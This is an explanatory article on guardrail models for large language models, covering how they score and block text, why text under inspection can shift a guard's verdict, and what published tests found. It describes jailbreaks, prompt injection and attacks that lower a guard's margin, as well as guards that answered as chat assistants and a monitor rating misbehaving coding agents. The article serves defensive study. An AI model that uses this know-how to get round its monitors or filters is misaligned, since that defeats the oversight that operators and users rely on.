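# Guardrail injection and the computing cost of guardrail models for large language models

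## What a guardrail model does with a request

A guardrail model is a machine-learning model that inspects the text going into or coming out of a large language model, called the protected model, and either allows or blocks that text. Developers usually train the protected model, which answers the user, to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers keep finding wordings that get past this training, and a guardrail adds a separate check. An operator can add or replace a guardrail without retraining the protected model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and comparative test of guardrails, consider this a distinct advantage because the filter leaves the protected model's abilities intact. Early filters looked for keywords, but most current ones are language models or small neural networks. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA all supply them.

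A guardrail runs on every request, so it uses computing power and adds waiting time. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, and that text can change its decision. How serious these problems are depends on what the guardrail reads and how much it has to write.

### From the user to the reader

Suppose a user asks an assistant on a company's website to summarise a web page. An input check reads the message before the protected model answers it. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this process for a service sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The operator sets up policies, such as a list of denied topics or a filter for sensitive information, and the service checks the message against all of them in parallel to save time. If the message passes, the protected model answers it, and the service checks the answer against the policies for outputs. If the answer also passes,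 the user receives it unchanged.

To summarise a web page, the protected model must first fetch it with a tool (a program it can call). The tool returns text that neither the user nor the operator wrote, and some systems check that text as well. In *RAISED* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from malicious instructions in such text, the experimenters ran a classifier on every new tool response. When it flagged a response, they replaced the whole response with a short notice that data was missing, and the agent carried on without the original text.

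Blocking an output costs the operator more than blocking an input. When the AWS service blocks an input, it returns a message that the operator wrote in advance, and the operator pays for the guardrail but not for the protected model. When it blocks an output, a preset message replaces the answer, but the protected model has already run, so the operator pays for both. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also lists two milder responses. The service can mask a name or an email address with a tag and deliver the rest, or it can only record what it detected, which lets an operator test a guardrail before it affects users.

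When a guardrail classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Claude models, the application receives a successful response rather than an error. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm. The application can then send the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic warns that harmless security work or life-science research can also trigger these classifiers. When the protected model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text without the "refusal" stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

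Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output check that waited for the full answer would delay all of the text. Redpanda's gateway software, which sits between applications and model providers, holds back each batch of text until the guardrail allows it. If the guardrail blocks a batch, the user sees the preset message in its place and the answer stops, but the gateway does not retract the earlier batches already on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to discard any such partial answer and to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal before continuing, because otherwise the refusals continue.

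A guardrail can also break down or run out of capacity. Redpanda's gateway rejects the request if it cannot complete the check, a policy called failing closed. A system that fails open delivers unchecked text when its guardrail is unavailable.

### Tokens, scores and thresholds

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their work falls into two phases. During prefill the model reads the prompt: it processes all the input tokens together and keeps the intermediate results. During decode it writes the answer, one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

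P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In ordinary decoding, the model generates one token per step, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. A 200-token answer therefore takes about 200 steps, while the model processes a 200-token prompt in one. A guardrail that is itself a language model has the same two phases. It processes the text it is checking, then generates a verdict that may be one token long or several hundred.

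Most verdicts are based on a score, a number that expresses how likely the text is to break the policy. The threshold is the value at which the guardrail starts to block. Meta's example code for the classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 shows a jailbreak score of 0.001 for a plain greeting. *RAISED* uses the same classifier but reverses the scale to give a safety score, and treats anything below 0.5 as an attack. Even a guardrail that only writes "safe" or "unsafe" has an underlying score, which is the probability of the word "unsafe" at that position.

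The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5 and can be chosen from data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its own guardrails, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. For a given classifier, a threshold that catches more attacks also blocks more harmless requests.

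### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest widely used guardrail model is a small text classifier. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which is very few for a language model. It belongs to the BERT family of models, which label text without generating any, so it has no decode phase. Its input is the text alone, with no added instructions, and its output is the label "benign" or "malicious" with a score.

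A fine-tuned guard is a general-purpose language model that developers have trained further to produce safety verdicts reliably. NVIDIA built one from Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters. This guard reads the user's prompt, along with any image and any response from the protected model. It returns separate safety labels for the prompt and the response and, on request, lists the categories that the text violated.

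Guards of this type usually receive the text inside a template. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a paper on how guards behave when a prompt contains retrieved documents, starts with the task and the categories of unsafe content. The conversation comes next, between two markers, followed by a question and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of the answer. The guard therefore receives the operator's policy and the attacker's words as a single piece of text.

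An LLM judge needs no special training because the operator describes the task to a general-purpose model in a prompt. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for systems in which several AI agents work together, divides the job among "experts", each with a fixed instruction and only the part of the event that it needs. One expert checks the user's latest message and another checks tool output. Each returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a short reason. To change the policy, the operator rewrites the prompt. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guardrails that work from a written policy, describes guard models that can now also accept new rules at run time without retraining.

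A reasoning guardrail writes an analysis before it gives its verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, reads a record of the interaction and a user-defined policy in which every rule has an identifier. It then writes one overall analysis and lists the identifiers of the rules that the interaction broke, or a reserved marker if it broke none. By the product above, each token of the verdict depends on the analysis that precedes it. This should help with difficult cases, and it gives a human reviewer something to read, but the verdict may not follow from the analysis. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues for testing both whether the stated reasons apply the policy and whether the decision follows from those reasons. Reasoning is optional in some models. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, with a reasoning mode that the operator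 can switch on or off.

An activation probe is a small classifier used in place of a second language model. Instead of the text, it reads the protected model's activations, the many internal values the model computes as it processes each token. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe gives the probability that the exchange is harmful after each token. A company that rents a model over the internet generally cannot attach a probe, because the probe needs access to the model's activations.

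Guardrails also differ in how much of the conversation they check. An input check covers only the request, and a check on the output alone can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use an exchange classifier, which assesses the output together with the input and repeats the assessment as the answer grows. Other guardrails check in finer steps. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which ran guard models on written opinions and injected text, describes Stream Qwen3Guard 8B, a model from September 2025 that classifies an answer token by token as it is written.

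### Attacks on the protected model and attacks on the guardrail

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards and give out harmful information. The attacker is normally the user. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which a model treats unauthorized text as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the text is in the user's own message, for instance to override the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, it is in a web page, an email or other outside material that the model reads during its task, and the user may well be the victim.

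Detecting indirect prompt injection takes some care, because a news article on the subject may quote an example without being an attack. For tool results, *MAS-Guard* therefore instructs the guardrail model to check whether the returned content works as a live instruction to the assistant, and to distinguish such instructions from quoted text and ordinary source material.

All these attacks target the protected model, but to reach it the attacker must also get past the guardrail. There are two ways to do this. In evasion, the guardrail inspects the harmful content but does not recognise it. In guardrail injection, something in the inspected text acts on the guardrail itself and changes its verdict, so the content is never properly inspected.

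The two look alike from outside because the guardrail allows a harmful text either way. They are also easy to confuse when the harmful text is a prompt injection. If a guardrail overlooks an injection meant for the protected model, that is evasion. Wang and colleagues ran 203 prompt-injection samples through several guardrails built on language models. They tested whether the samples made the guardrails abandon their safety analysis, and separately counted how many samples the guardrails passed as safe.

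### When an attack succeeds

Getting past the guardrail is not enough for the attacker, because the protected model may still refuse. Wang and colleagues put the condition for a successful attack as a conjunction. For a guardrail that inspects the prompt P, with R as the protected model's response and G as the attacker's harmful goal, it reads:

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true

For an output check, R takes the place of P in the first half. If a system has both checks, both must allow.

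"Judge" in this formula means a grader that the experimenters use afterwards to decide whether the response did the harm. It is not part of the defence, but its strictness affects the results. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Cunningham and colleagues used a list of criteria for each question and counted a response as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the response of a model without safeguards. Success rates from the two papers are therefore hard to compare.

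Three error rates follow from the condition. Suppose an input guardrail receives 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. It blocks 70 of the attacks and lets 30 through. The protected model refuses 18 of those 30 and answers the other 12 harmfully. The guardrail also flags 20 of the harmless requests.

- Pass rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through: 30 / 100 = 30%.
- Attack success rate, the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and also obtain a harmful answer: 12 / 100 = 12%.
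- False positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail flags: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.

The difference between the 30% pass rate and the 12% attack success rate comes entirely from the protected model. With the same guardrail in front of a model that refuses nothing, the attack success rate could rise to 30% while the pass rate stayed the same. The pass rate is therefore the better measure of the guardrail alone.

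That holds less well for output checks, where Wang and colleagues count a pass only when the guardrail fails to detect a harmful response. Suppose the protected model refuses 60 of 100 attacks and answers 40 harmfully, and the guardrail catches 28 of the 40. The pass rate and the attack success rate are then both 12%, although the guardrail has missed 30% of the harmful answers. The protected model's refusals again lower the pass rate, so measuring it on outputs can make a guardrail look better than measuring it on inputs would.

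Attacks make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of a test set, so even with a false positive rate of 2%, most blocked requests can be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests were attacks, the input guardrail from the example would block 70 attacks and about 2,000 harmless requests, so about 97% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would block only about 100 harmless requests, though the threshold needed for that would probably let more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of real traffic, and they say that this and its computing cost limited how practical it was to deploy.

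## Why text under inspection can change the verdict

When a guardrail is a language model, the text it checks is part of its prompt. The operator's policy, the user's message and the question about that message form one sequence of tokens, and the verdict is the model's prediction of the next token. Everything in the sequence can affect that prediction, including words an attacker wrote.

### One sequence for policy and message

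*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned its general-purpose model Llama2-7b into a guard. The guard's prompt has the layout described earlier, with the policy before the conversation and the question after it. Each possible answer, "safe" or "unsafe", is a single token for this model, so one prediction gives both the verdict and its score.

ShieldGemma, a guard that Google built from its Gemma 2 models, orders its prompt differently. According to *shieldgemma-2b*, Google's model card for the smallest version, the prompt first gives the model the role of a policy expert. The inspected text comes next, between two control tokens, followed by the policy and a question whose answer must start with "Yes" or "No".

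The inspected text can affect the verdict in either order. A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates the vector at each position with information from the positions before it. Training determines how much each earlier token counts. The verdict comes last, so it depends on the whole prompt. In ShieldGemma's order, the policy comes after the inspected text, so that text can also affect the vectors that represent the policy.

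In ordinary models, a token's starting vector doesn't encode who wrote it, so the word "safe" starts with the same vector in the operator's policy as in an attacker's message. Only wording and markers show where the inspected text begins and ends, and these are also tokens, which the model has merely learned to respond to. *ASIDE* (2025) treats the shared starting vector as a design choice that developers could change. It proposes an architecture that rotates the vectors of data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens from the first layer onward.

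Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers removed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a standard called Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which the database runs an attacker's data as a command. Parameterised queries solve this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the data as a command.

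David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get an equally complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he writes that inside such a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, marking the data and training a model to prefer instructions all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Bousetouane (2026) similarly argues in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that labels and delimiters in the text are not a complete security boundary for AI agents, because trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same computation.

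In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measured how poorly models separate the two by placing small, harmless requests inside text that a model should only process. In one case, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ended with a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appeared in the answer, the model had carried out the request. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, classified the passage as negative and then answered the question. Two of Google's Gemma models only classified the passage.

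The score is based on the requests that a model answers when they appear among its instructions. It is the share of those requests that the model does not answer when they appear in the data instead. If a model answers 90 requests among its instructions but only 60 of the same 90 in the data, its separation score is 30 / 90, or 33%. Across 9,160 test items, none of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation. These were general-purpose models from 2024 that could write anything in reply. In a guard that must choose between two words, an instruction in the inspected text could only show up as a change in how likely the guard is to choose each word.

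Guard developers partly rely on this sensitivity to text. Inan and colleagues wanted operators to be able to change the policy by editing the prompt, so in some training examples they deleted every category that the conversation violated and changed the correct label to "safe". The same conversation could then be unsafe under one prompt and safe under another. NVIDIA, which also distributes ShieldGemma, warns that this guard is "highly sensitive" to how the operator words the policy. Such a guard has learned to change its verdict in response to certain words in its prompt, but it has only learned cues for telling the operator's words from the attacker's.

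### The verdict as a margin

At the last position of the prompt, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The guard's verdict needs only two of these. If s_unsafe and s_safe are the logits of the two possible answers, the margin is m = s_unsafe − s_safe, and the probability of "unsafe" is

p(unsafe) = exp(s_unsafe) / (exp(s_unsafe) + exp(s_safe)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

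The sample code on Google's card makes this calculation for "Yes" and "No". Its test request is for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", and the result is 0.731, which corresponds to a margin of 1.

Suppose a harmful request has a margin of 2, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. The attacker adds words that lower the margin by 3, to −1, and the probability falls to 0.27, although the request is just as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of zero, so a guard with this threshold blocks the original request and allows the altered one. *ShieldGemma*, a documentation page by Mozilla.ai, gives 0.5 as the default threshold.

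With a threshold of 0.2, the guard blocks both versions. That threshold corresponds to a margin of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, so the attacker needs a shift of about −3.4. The lower threshold makes the attack harder by a fixed amount, but a large enough shift still succeeds. Requests that the guard was already unsure about are the easiest to get past it. A request with a margin of 5 has a probability of 0.993, and the same shift of −3 lowers it only to 0.88, which is above either threshold.

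The lower threshold blocks more harmless requests. Suppose that of 1,000 harmless requests, 20 score above 0.5 and another 60 score between 0.2 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would then raise the false positive rate from 2% to 8%. On 100,000 harmless requests a day, that is 6,000 more blocked requests, even if nobody attacks the system. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared commercial guardrails and found that highly sensitive ones often flagged harmless queries, especially requests to review code.

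The choice of threshold is only open to an operator who receives a score. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on the guard, criticises earlier guards that returned only a label for this reason. Its own formula has two extra settings, T and α, with LL for the logarithm of a token's probability:

p(Yes) = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

This reduces to the formula above when α is 0 and T is 1, the values used for Google's published results. A higher T moves all scores towards 0.5 without changing their order, so an operator could get the same decisions by moving the threshold.

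The other setting, α, matters when the model gives both words a low probability. Suppose the inspected text makes another word the most likely start of the answer, leaving "Yes" with a probability of 0.001 and "No" with 0.002. With α at 0, the score is 0.33, the same as if the probabilities were 0.33 and 0.67. With α at 0.01, the score is 0.48, which reflects how little basis the guard has for a decision. That score would still fall below a threshold of 0.5, so the operator has to choose α and the threshold together.

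Reading only the "Yes" and "No" scores also limits what an attacker can achieve. The successor model ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, can generate text, but Google designed it to run in scoring mode, where it only predicts whether the next token is "Yes" or "No". Inspected content can't make a guard in this mode write a misleading explanation or start a conversation, but it can still change the difference between the two scores.

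### What each kind of guardrail is exposed to

A small text classifier cannot obey an instruction, because its input contains no task that an attacker could replace and it was trained only to assign labels. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, whose smaller version has 22 million parameters, was trained on a large corpus of known attacks. Text can still mislead such a classifier, for instance if an attack resembles nothing in that corpus. Its failures are therefore cases of evasion. Words lower the score because the classifier has learned to associate them with harmless text.

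An LLM judge can overlook harmful content, and it can also follow instructions in the text it inspects, because it needs the ability to follow instructions to work as a judge. The judge in OpenAI's Guardrails framework gives each request a confidence score, according to Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025). This score looks more objective than a bare "allow", but it comes from the same sequence of tokens, so instructions in the text can influence it too.

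Fine-tuned guards fall between the classifier and the judge. Training has narrowed their usual output to a verdict, but the underlying general model can still generate other text. Inan and colleagues note that Llama Guard will complete any text it receives. If someone uses it as a chat model, it may produce unethical or unsafe language, since Meta gave it no safety training for conversation.

A reasoning guardrail writes an analysis, then bases its verdict on both the analysis and the inspected text. The text can therefore affect the verdict directly and through the analysis. Suppose the guardrail outputs "unsafe" with a probability of 0.95 when its analysis identifies the harm, and 0.10 when it doesn't. If 90% of its analyses identify the harm in a given request, it flags the request in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5% of runs. If added text reduces the 90% to 30%, the guardrail flags the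 request in only 35.5% of runs, even though the step from analysis to verdict hasn't changed.

The analysis can also help, because a model that writes down what a passage is meant to do may detect that the passage is addressed to the guardrail. Determining which effect is larger requires measurement. ShieldGemma's template avoids the issue by requiring the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can neither help nor harm the verdict.

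An activation probe reads the protected model's activations and takes no instructions. The attacker's text still shapes those activations, so an attacker needs text that obtains a harmful answer while the activations look harmless to the probe. That may be difficult if the activations reflect the harm even when the wording disguises it. Earlier work that Zverev and colleagues cite gives some reason for hope, because it detected instructions hidden in data by comparing a model's activations before and after it read the data. However, the probe has access to the text only through the protected model, so if the model represents a harmful request as innocent, the probe receives that innocent representation.

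### When the guard and the protected model fail together

A guardrail helps most when it fails on different attacks from the protected model. Take again a guard that lets 30 of 100 attacks through, and suppose that the protected model on its own would answer 40 of the 100 harmfully. If the two fail independently, the model answers 40% of the 30 harmfully, which makes 12 successful attacks. If every attack that gets past the guard is also one that the protected model would answer, all 30 succeed. In general,

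P(both fail) = P(guard fails) × P(protected model fails | guard fails)

The guard's pass rate is only the first factor. The second depends on how similar the two models' weaknesses are, and testing the guard alone does not measure it.

There are good reasons to expect models from the same family to share weaknesses, and Llama Guard 4 is an extreme case. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, its developers started from Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model in which some layers each have one component that processes every token and sixteen that process only some. They deleted the sixteen and trained the remaining model for safety classification, with no further general training. The guard also splits text into tokens in the same way as the Llama 4 models. An operator who places it in front of Llama 4 Scout is using a guard that inherited its general knowledge, and probably some of its weaknesses,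 from the model it protects. But the guard was later trained for a different task, so the two won't fail on exactly the same inputs.

The overlap should be greatest when an operator prompts the same model to act as both assistant and judge. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, said in October 2025 that judges of this kind in OpenAI's Guardrails framework had returned false verdicts. The company's account, *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), calls the approach "inherently flawed" because an attacker can compromise both models in the same way. The demonstration shows that this failure is possible but gives no failure rate, and HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

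A guard from another model family should share fewer weaknesses with the protected model, but some overlap is likely to remain. Developers train most large models on similar text from the internet and then teach them to follow instructions, so different models will often treat the same passage as an instruction.

### Whether one language model can guard another

Some critics argue that a language model can never guard another because the guard has the same weakness it is meant to compensate for. If text can take over the protected model, they reason, it can also take over the guard, and any third model added to check the guard.

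One reply is that the attacker's text must work on two models at once. The protected model has to treat it as a request and fulfil it, while the guard has to classify it as safe. Wording that helps with one model may hurt with the other. For example, a request disguised well enough to pass the guard may no longer make sense to the protected model. Meta recommends checking both inputs and outputs for additional security, which means the attacker must also get the protected model's response past the guard.

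This reply assumes that the two models do not fail together, so it is weaker when they come from the same family. Repeated attempts also weaken it. If each attempt independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. However, David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine an attack, and advises operators to log enough of the system's activity to notice the early failures.

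Another reply is that a model trained only to classify should be less inclined to follow instructions than one trained to be a helpful assistant. Zverev and colleagues mention a defence that replaces general assistants with models trained for one task and never taught to follow instructions. Such models can't hold a conversation, but a guard doesn't need to. Many guards are not trained this narrowly, however. Inan and colleagues framed safety classification as an instruction-following task so that Llama Guard could apply policies that were not in its training data. Operators find this flexibility most convenient, but it also leaves an opening for attackers, because a guard that accepts any policy in plain language has to remain good at following plain-language instructions.

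Much of the disagreement is about whether a guard must stop every attack or only reduce the share that succeed. A guard model cannot guarantee that it will stop every attack, because it separates its policy from the text it inspects only as far as it has learned to. David C says that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection, and recommends limiting what a system can do through ordinary software rules that do not depend on a language model. But he also lists detection among the ways to reduce the risk, and his warning is about products that claim to "stop" the attacks. A guard that an attacker can sometimes manipulate may still reduce the share of attacks that succeed.

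Inan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Meta's Llama Guard "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks". In the model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta also warns of "adversarial attacks or prompt injection attacks that could bypass or alter its intended use", and refers developers to Llama Prompt Guard 2 for detecting them. In practice, this means adding a classifier that cannot follow instructions to a guard model that can.

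## What tests of guardrail models have found

Meta advises adding a simple classifier to an instruction-following guard. Wang and colleagues tested how many of the same jailbreaks each kind detects, then ran prompt injections through the guardrails built on language models.

### Jailbreaks

Four of the nine defences in the comparison are guardrail models of the main types. Llama Guard is Meta's original guard, from 2023. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, is a fine-tuned guard with 7 billion parameters. GuardReasoner is a reasoning guardrail. Prompt Guard, the 2024 predecessor of Llama Prompt Guard 2, is a small classifier. The experimenters ran the first three on both inputs and outputs, and Prompt Guard on inputs only.

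Each guardrail protected two models in turn. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses most attacks without a guardrail, while Vicuna-13b refuses far fewer. The attacks came from nine published jailbreak methods and included 1,000 prompts that people had circulated online, 315 prompts in Bengali, prompts produced by automated searches, and conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. The averages below give each attack method equal weight.

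| Guardrail | Text checked | Pass rate, Llama 3 | Attack success, Llama 3 | Pass rate, Vicuna | Attack success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% | – | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard | input | 70.4% | 22.7% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard | output | 22.5% | 22.5% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard | input | 35.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard | output | 15.8% | 15.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
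| Prompt Guard | input | 59.7% | 16.3% | 59.6% | 34.3% |
| GuardReasoner | input | 28.0% | 13.5% | 27.4% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner | output | 14.1% | 14.1% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

The pass rates of input and output checks are not comparable, because the protected model's refusals also lower the pass rate of output checks. For every output check in the table, the pass rate equals the attack success rate. WildGuard therefore seems to let through 35.2% of attacks when it checks inputs and only 15.8% when it checks outputs, although attacks succeed slightly less often when it checks inputs. Wang and colleagues still rank all versions together by pass rate, and put GuardReasoner's output version first.

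Measured by attack success rate, GuardReasoner did best on both Llama 3 and Vicuna when it checked inputs. Llama Guard made almost no difference on Llama 3, and most of the attacks that worked on Vicuna without Llama Guard still worked with it.

WildGuard flagged more than 10% of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic when it read only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also read the answer. An operator might therefore accept the slightly higher attack success rate that comes with checking the answer as well.

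Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 circulated jailbreaks but none of the Bengali prompts, and it let through 99.5% of the prompts from one of the two multi-turn methods. One would expect this from a classifier trained on known attacks.

The other multi-turn method uses AI agents that adjust the conversation as it goes. Against Llama 3, it succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and between 91% and 96% of the time with any of the four guardrails. GuardReasoner's lowest average attack success rate is 13.5%, and this method accounts for about 10 of those percentage points. Across the other eight methods, the average attack success rate is 15.2% without a guardrail and 3.7% with GuardReasoner checking inputs. How effective these guardrails look therefore depends heavily on how many multi-turn attacks a test includes.

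The results also give some evidence on whether a guardrail and the model it protects fail on the same attacks. For one method that disguises harmful requests, every guardrail received the same 100 prompts. Without a guardrail, Llama 3 answered 10 of them harmfully. WildGuard let through 50, so about 5 attacks should have succeeded if the two models failed independently, but 8 did. On a similar set written for Vicuna, fewer attacks succeeded than expected. Without a guardrail, 78 succeeded, and WildGuard let through 49, so about 38 should have succeeded if failures were independent, but 33 did. These counts are too small to settle whether the models tend to fail on the same attacks, but they show that the overlap has to be measured for each pair of models.

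### Injection samples from a public set

For the separate injection test, Wang and colleagues took 203 samples from the public dataset deepset/prompt-injections. All the guardrails built on language models continued to check the text for threats, but their ability to recognise the samples as attacks was, in the authors' words, "modest at best".

The first result is reassuring only about a crude failure, in which a guardrail produces arbitrary, irrelevant output, such as "hello world", instead of an analysis. The authors looked for this kind of output. If a sample had led a guardrail to write "safe", the test would have counted that as an ordinary pass, as it did when a guardrail overlooked the attack. The test therefore can't distinguish guardrail injection from evasion.

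Some of the passes may not have been errors. If a guard's policy covers violence and weapons but not injection, passing a harmless sentence that tells an assistant to change the subject is correct. A high pass rate on injection samples can therefore mean that the guard is weak or that its policy doesn't mention injection.

The samples also differ from what a targeted attacker would send. Their writers targeted chatbots and other assistants rather than guardrails, and nobody revised a sample after a guardrail rejected it. Guardrail developers may also have trained on the same public examples. For similar samples, zero failures in 203 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The trials do not put a limit on the failure rate for text written to attack a particular guardrail.

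The pass rate on any fixed test set is an average over prompts that someone else chose, so it can understate the success of an attacker, who needs only one wording that works. Suppose a guard lets through 20 of 1,000 test prompts, a pass rate of 2%. If one of those 20 wordings also works for other harmful requests, the pass rate for an attacker who reuses it could be close to 100%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

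*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), a single-author preprint, examined whether guard models score as well on new prompts as on public ones. It tested ten open guard models from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The models should have refused 935 of these prompts and allowed 510.

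Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%. It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones. Harmful prompts make up 64.7% of the set, so a guard that blocked everything would be 64.7% accurate, and seven of the ten guards scored lower than that.

Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Young reports that every guard was less accurate on the new prompts, and suggests that developers may have trained on the public benchmarks or fitted their guards too closely to them.

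However, the two sets differ in their share of harmless conversations, which make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so it did perform worse on the new prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B caught little more than a fifth of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8% almost entirely because the new set has so few harmless conversations.

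Qwen3Guard's fall could be due to the subtlety of the new prompts as well as their novelty. Many of them give a plausible professional reason for the request, while the public benchmark prompts tend to state the harm openly. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt labelled harmful, the user asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In another, a bereaved customer wants a late refund. A guard that passes these may be applying its policy correctly. Young reports very high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, but this shows only that they applied the same standard.

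The paper also has smaller problems. Its prompt counts by source add up to 1,545, not 1,445. Young reports in one place that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts, and in another that the model missed 51%. Young acknowledges that the new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and that the results cannot prove contamination. The safest conclusion is that a high score on public prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on unfamiliar ones.

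A better-controlled test would keep the texts the same and make them unfamiliar to the guard in some other way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes such a test of an LLM judge that reviews records of the company's own coding agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed the relevant category from the judge's prompt and ran it again on cases it had rated 3. The judge still rated 95% of them at least 2, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these cases. The judge looks for misbehaving agents rather than hostile users, but the result shows how much a judge's ratings can depend on the operator naming a problem in advance.

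### Guards that answered instead of judging

Two of the ten guards sometimes replied to a prompt as if they were chat assistants, and some of these replies contained harmful content. Young counted such replies in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. A program identified them by their length and conversational style, and Young confirmed only a sample by hand.

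Wang and colleagues saw no guardrail abandon its task, but they used different guards and different prompts. Young attributes the behaviour to the general-purpose chat models that developers turned into these guards. This fits the earlier point that fine-tuning narrows a model's usual output without removing its other abilities. Young's result is the closest in the two studies to guardrail injection, because the guards responded to the inspected text as a request to themselves. However, making a guard start a conversation does not necessarily make it return "safe".

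Young warns that the failure turns a defence into a source of harmful content. In most systems the user never sees the guard's output, so a missing verdict is the more likely result. A system that fails open would then pass the request on unchecked. Reading only the guard's scores for the two verdict words would avoid the stray text.

The text around the inspected message also affected some guards. Young repeated the test on five of the guards with seven prompt templates, most of them designed for other guards. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five, but its accuracy fell the most on the new prompts. This does not fit Young's suggestion that such stability may indicate how well a guard will handle new attacks.

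### Model size and detection

Young found that the smaller guard model was more accurate than the larger one in two families, the opposite of what Young had expected. ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% and ShieldGemma-9B scored 54.7%. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion.

Much of the difference between the two Llama Guards is in how readily they block prompts. The smaller one caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but also blocked 35.9% of harmless ones, while the larger caught 21.8% and blocked 2.7%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 21.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 19.1 for the larger, nearly a tie. The same calculation gives 39.2 points for the smaller ShieldGemma and 28.1 for the larger, a clearer lead for the smaller model. Young recorded written verdicts rather than scores, so the data cannot show whether a different threshold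 would have closed the ShieldGemma gap.

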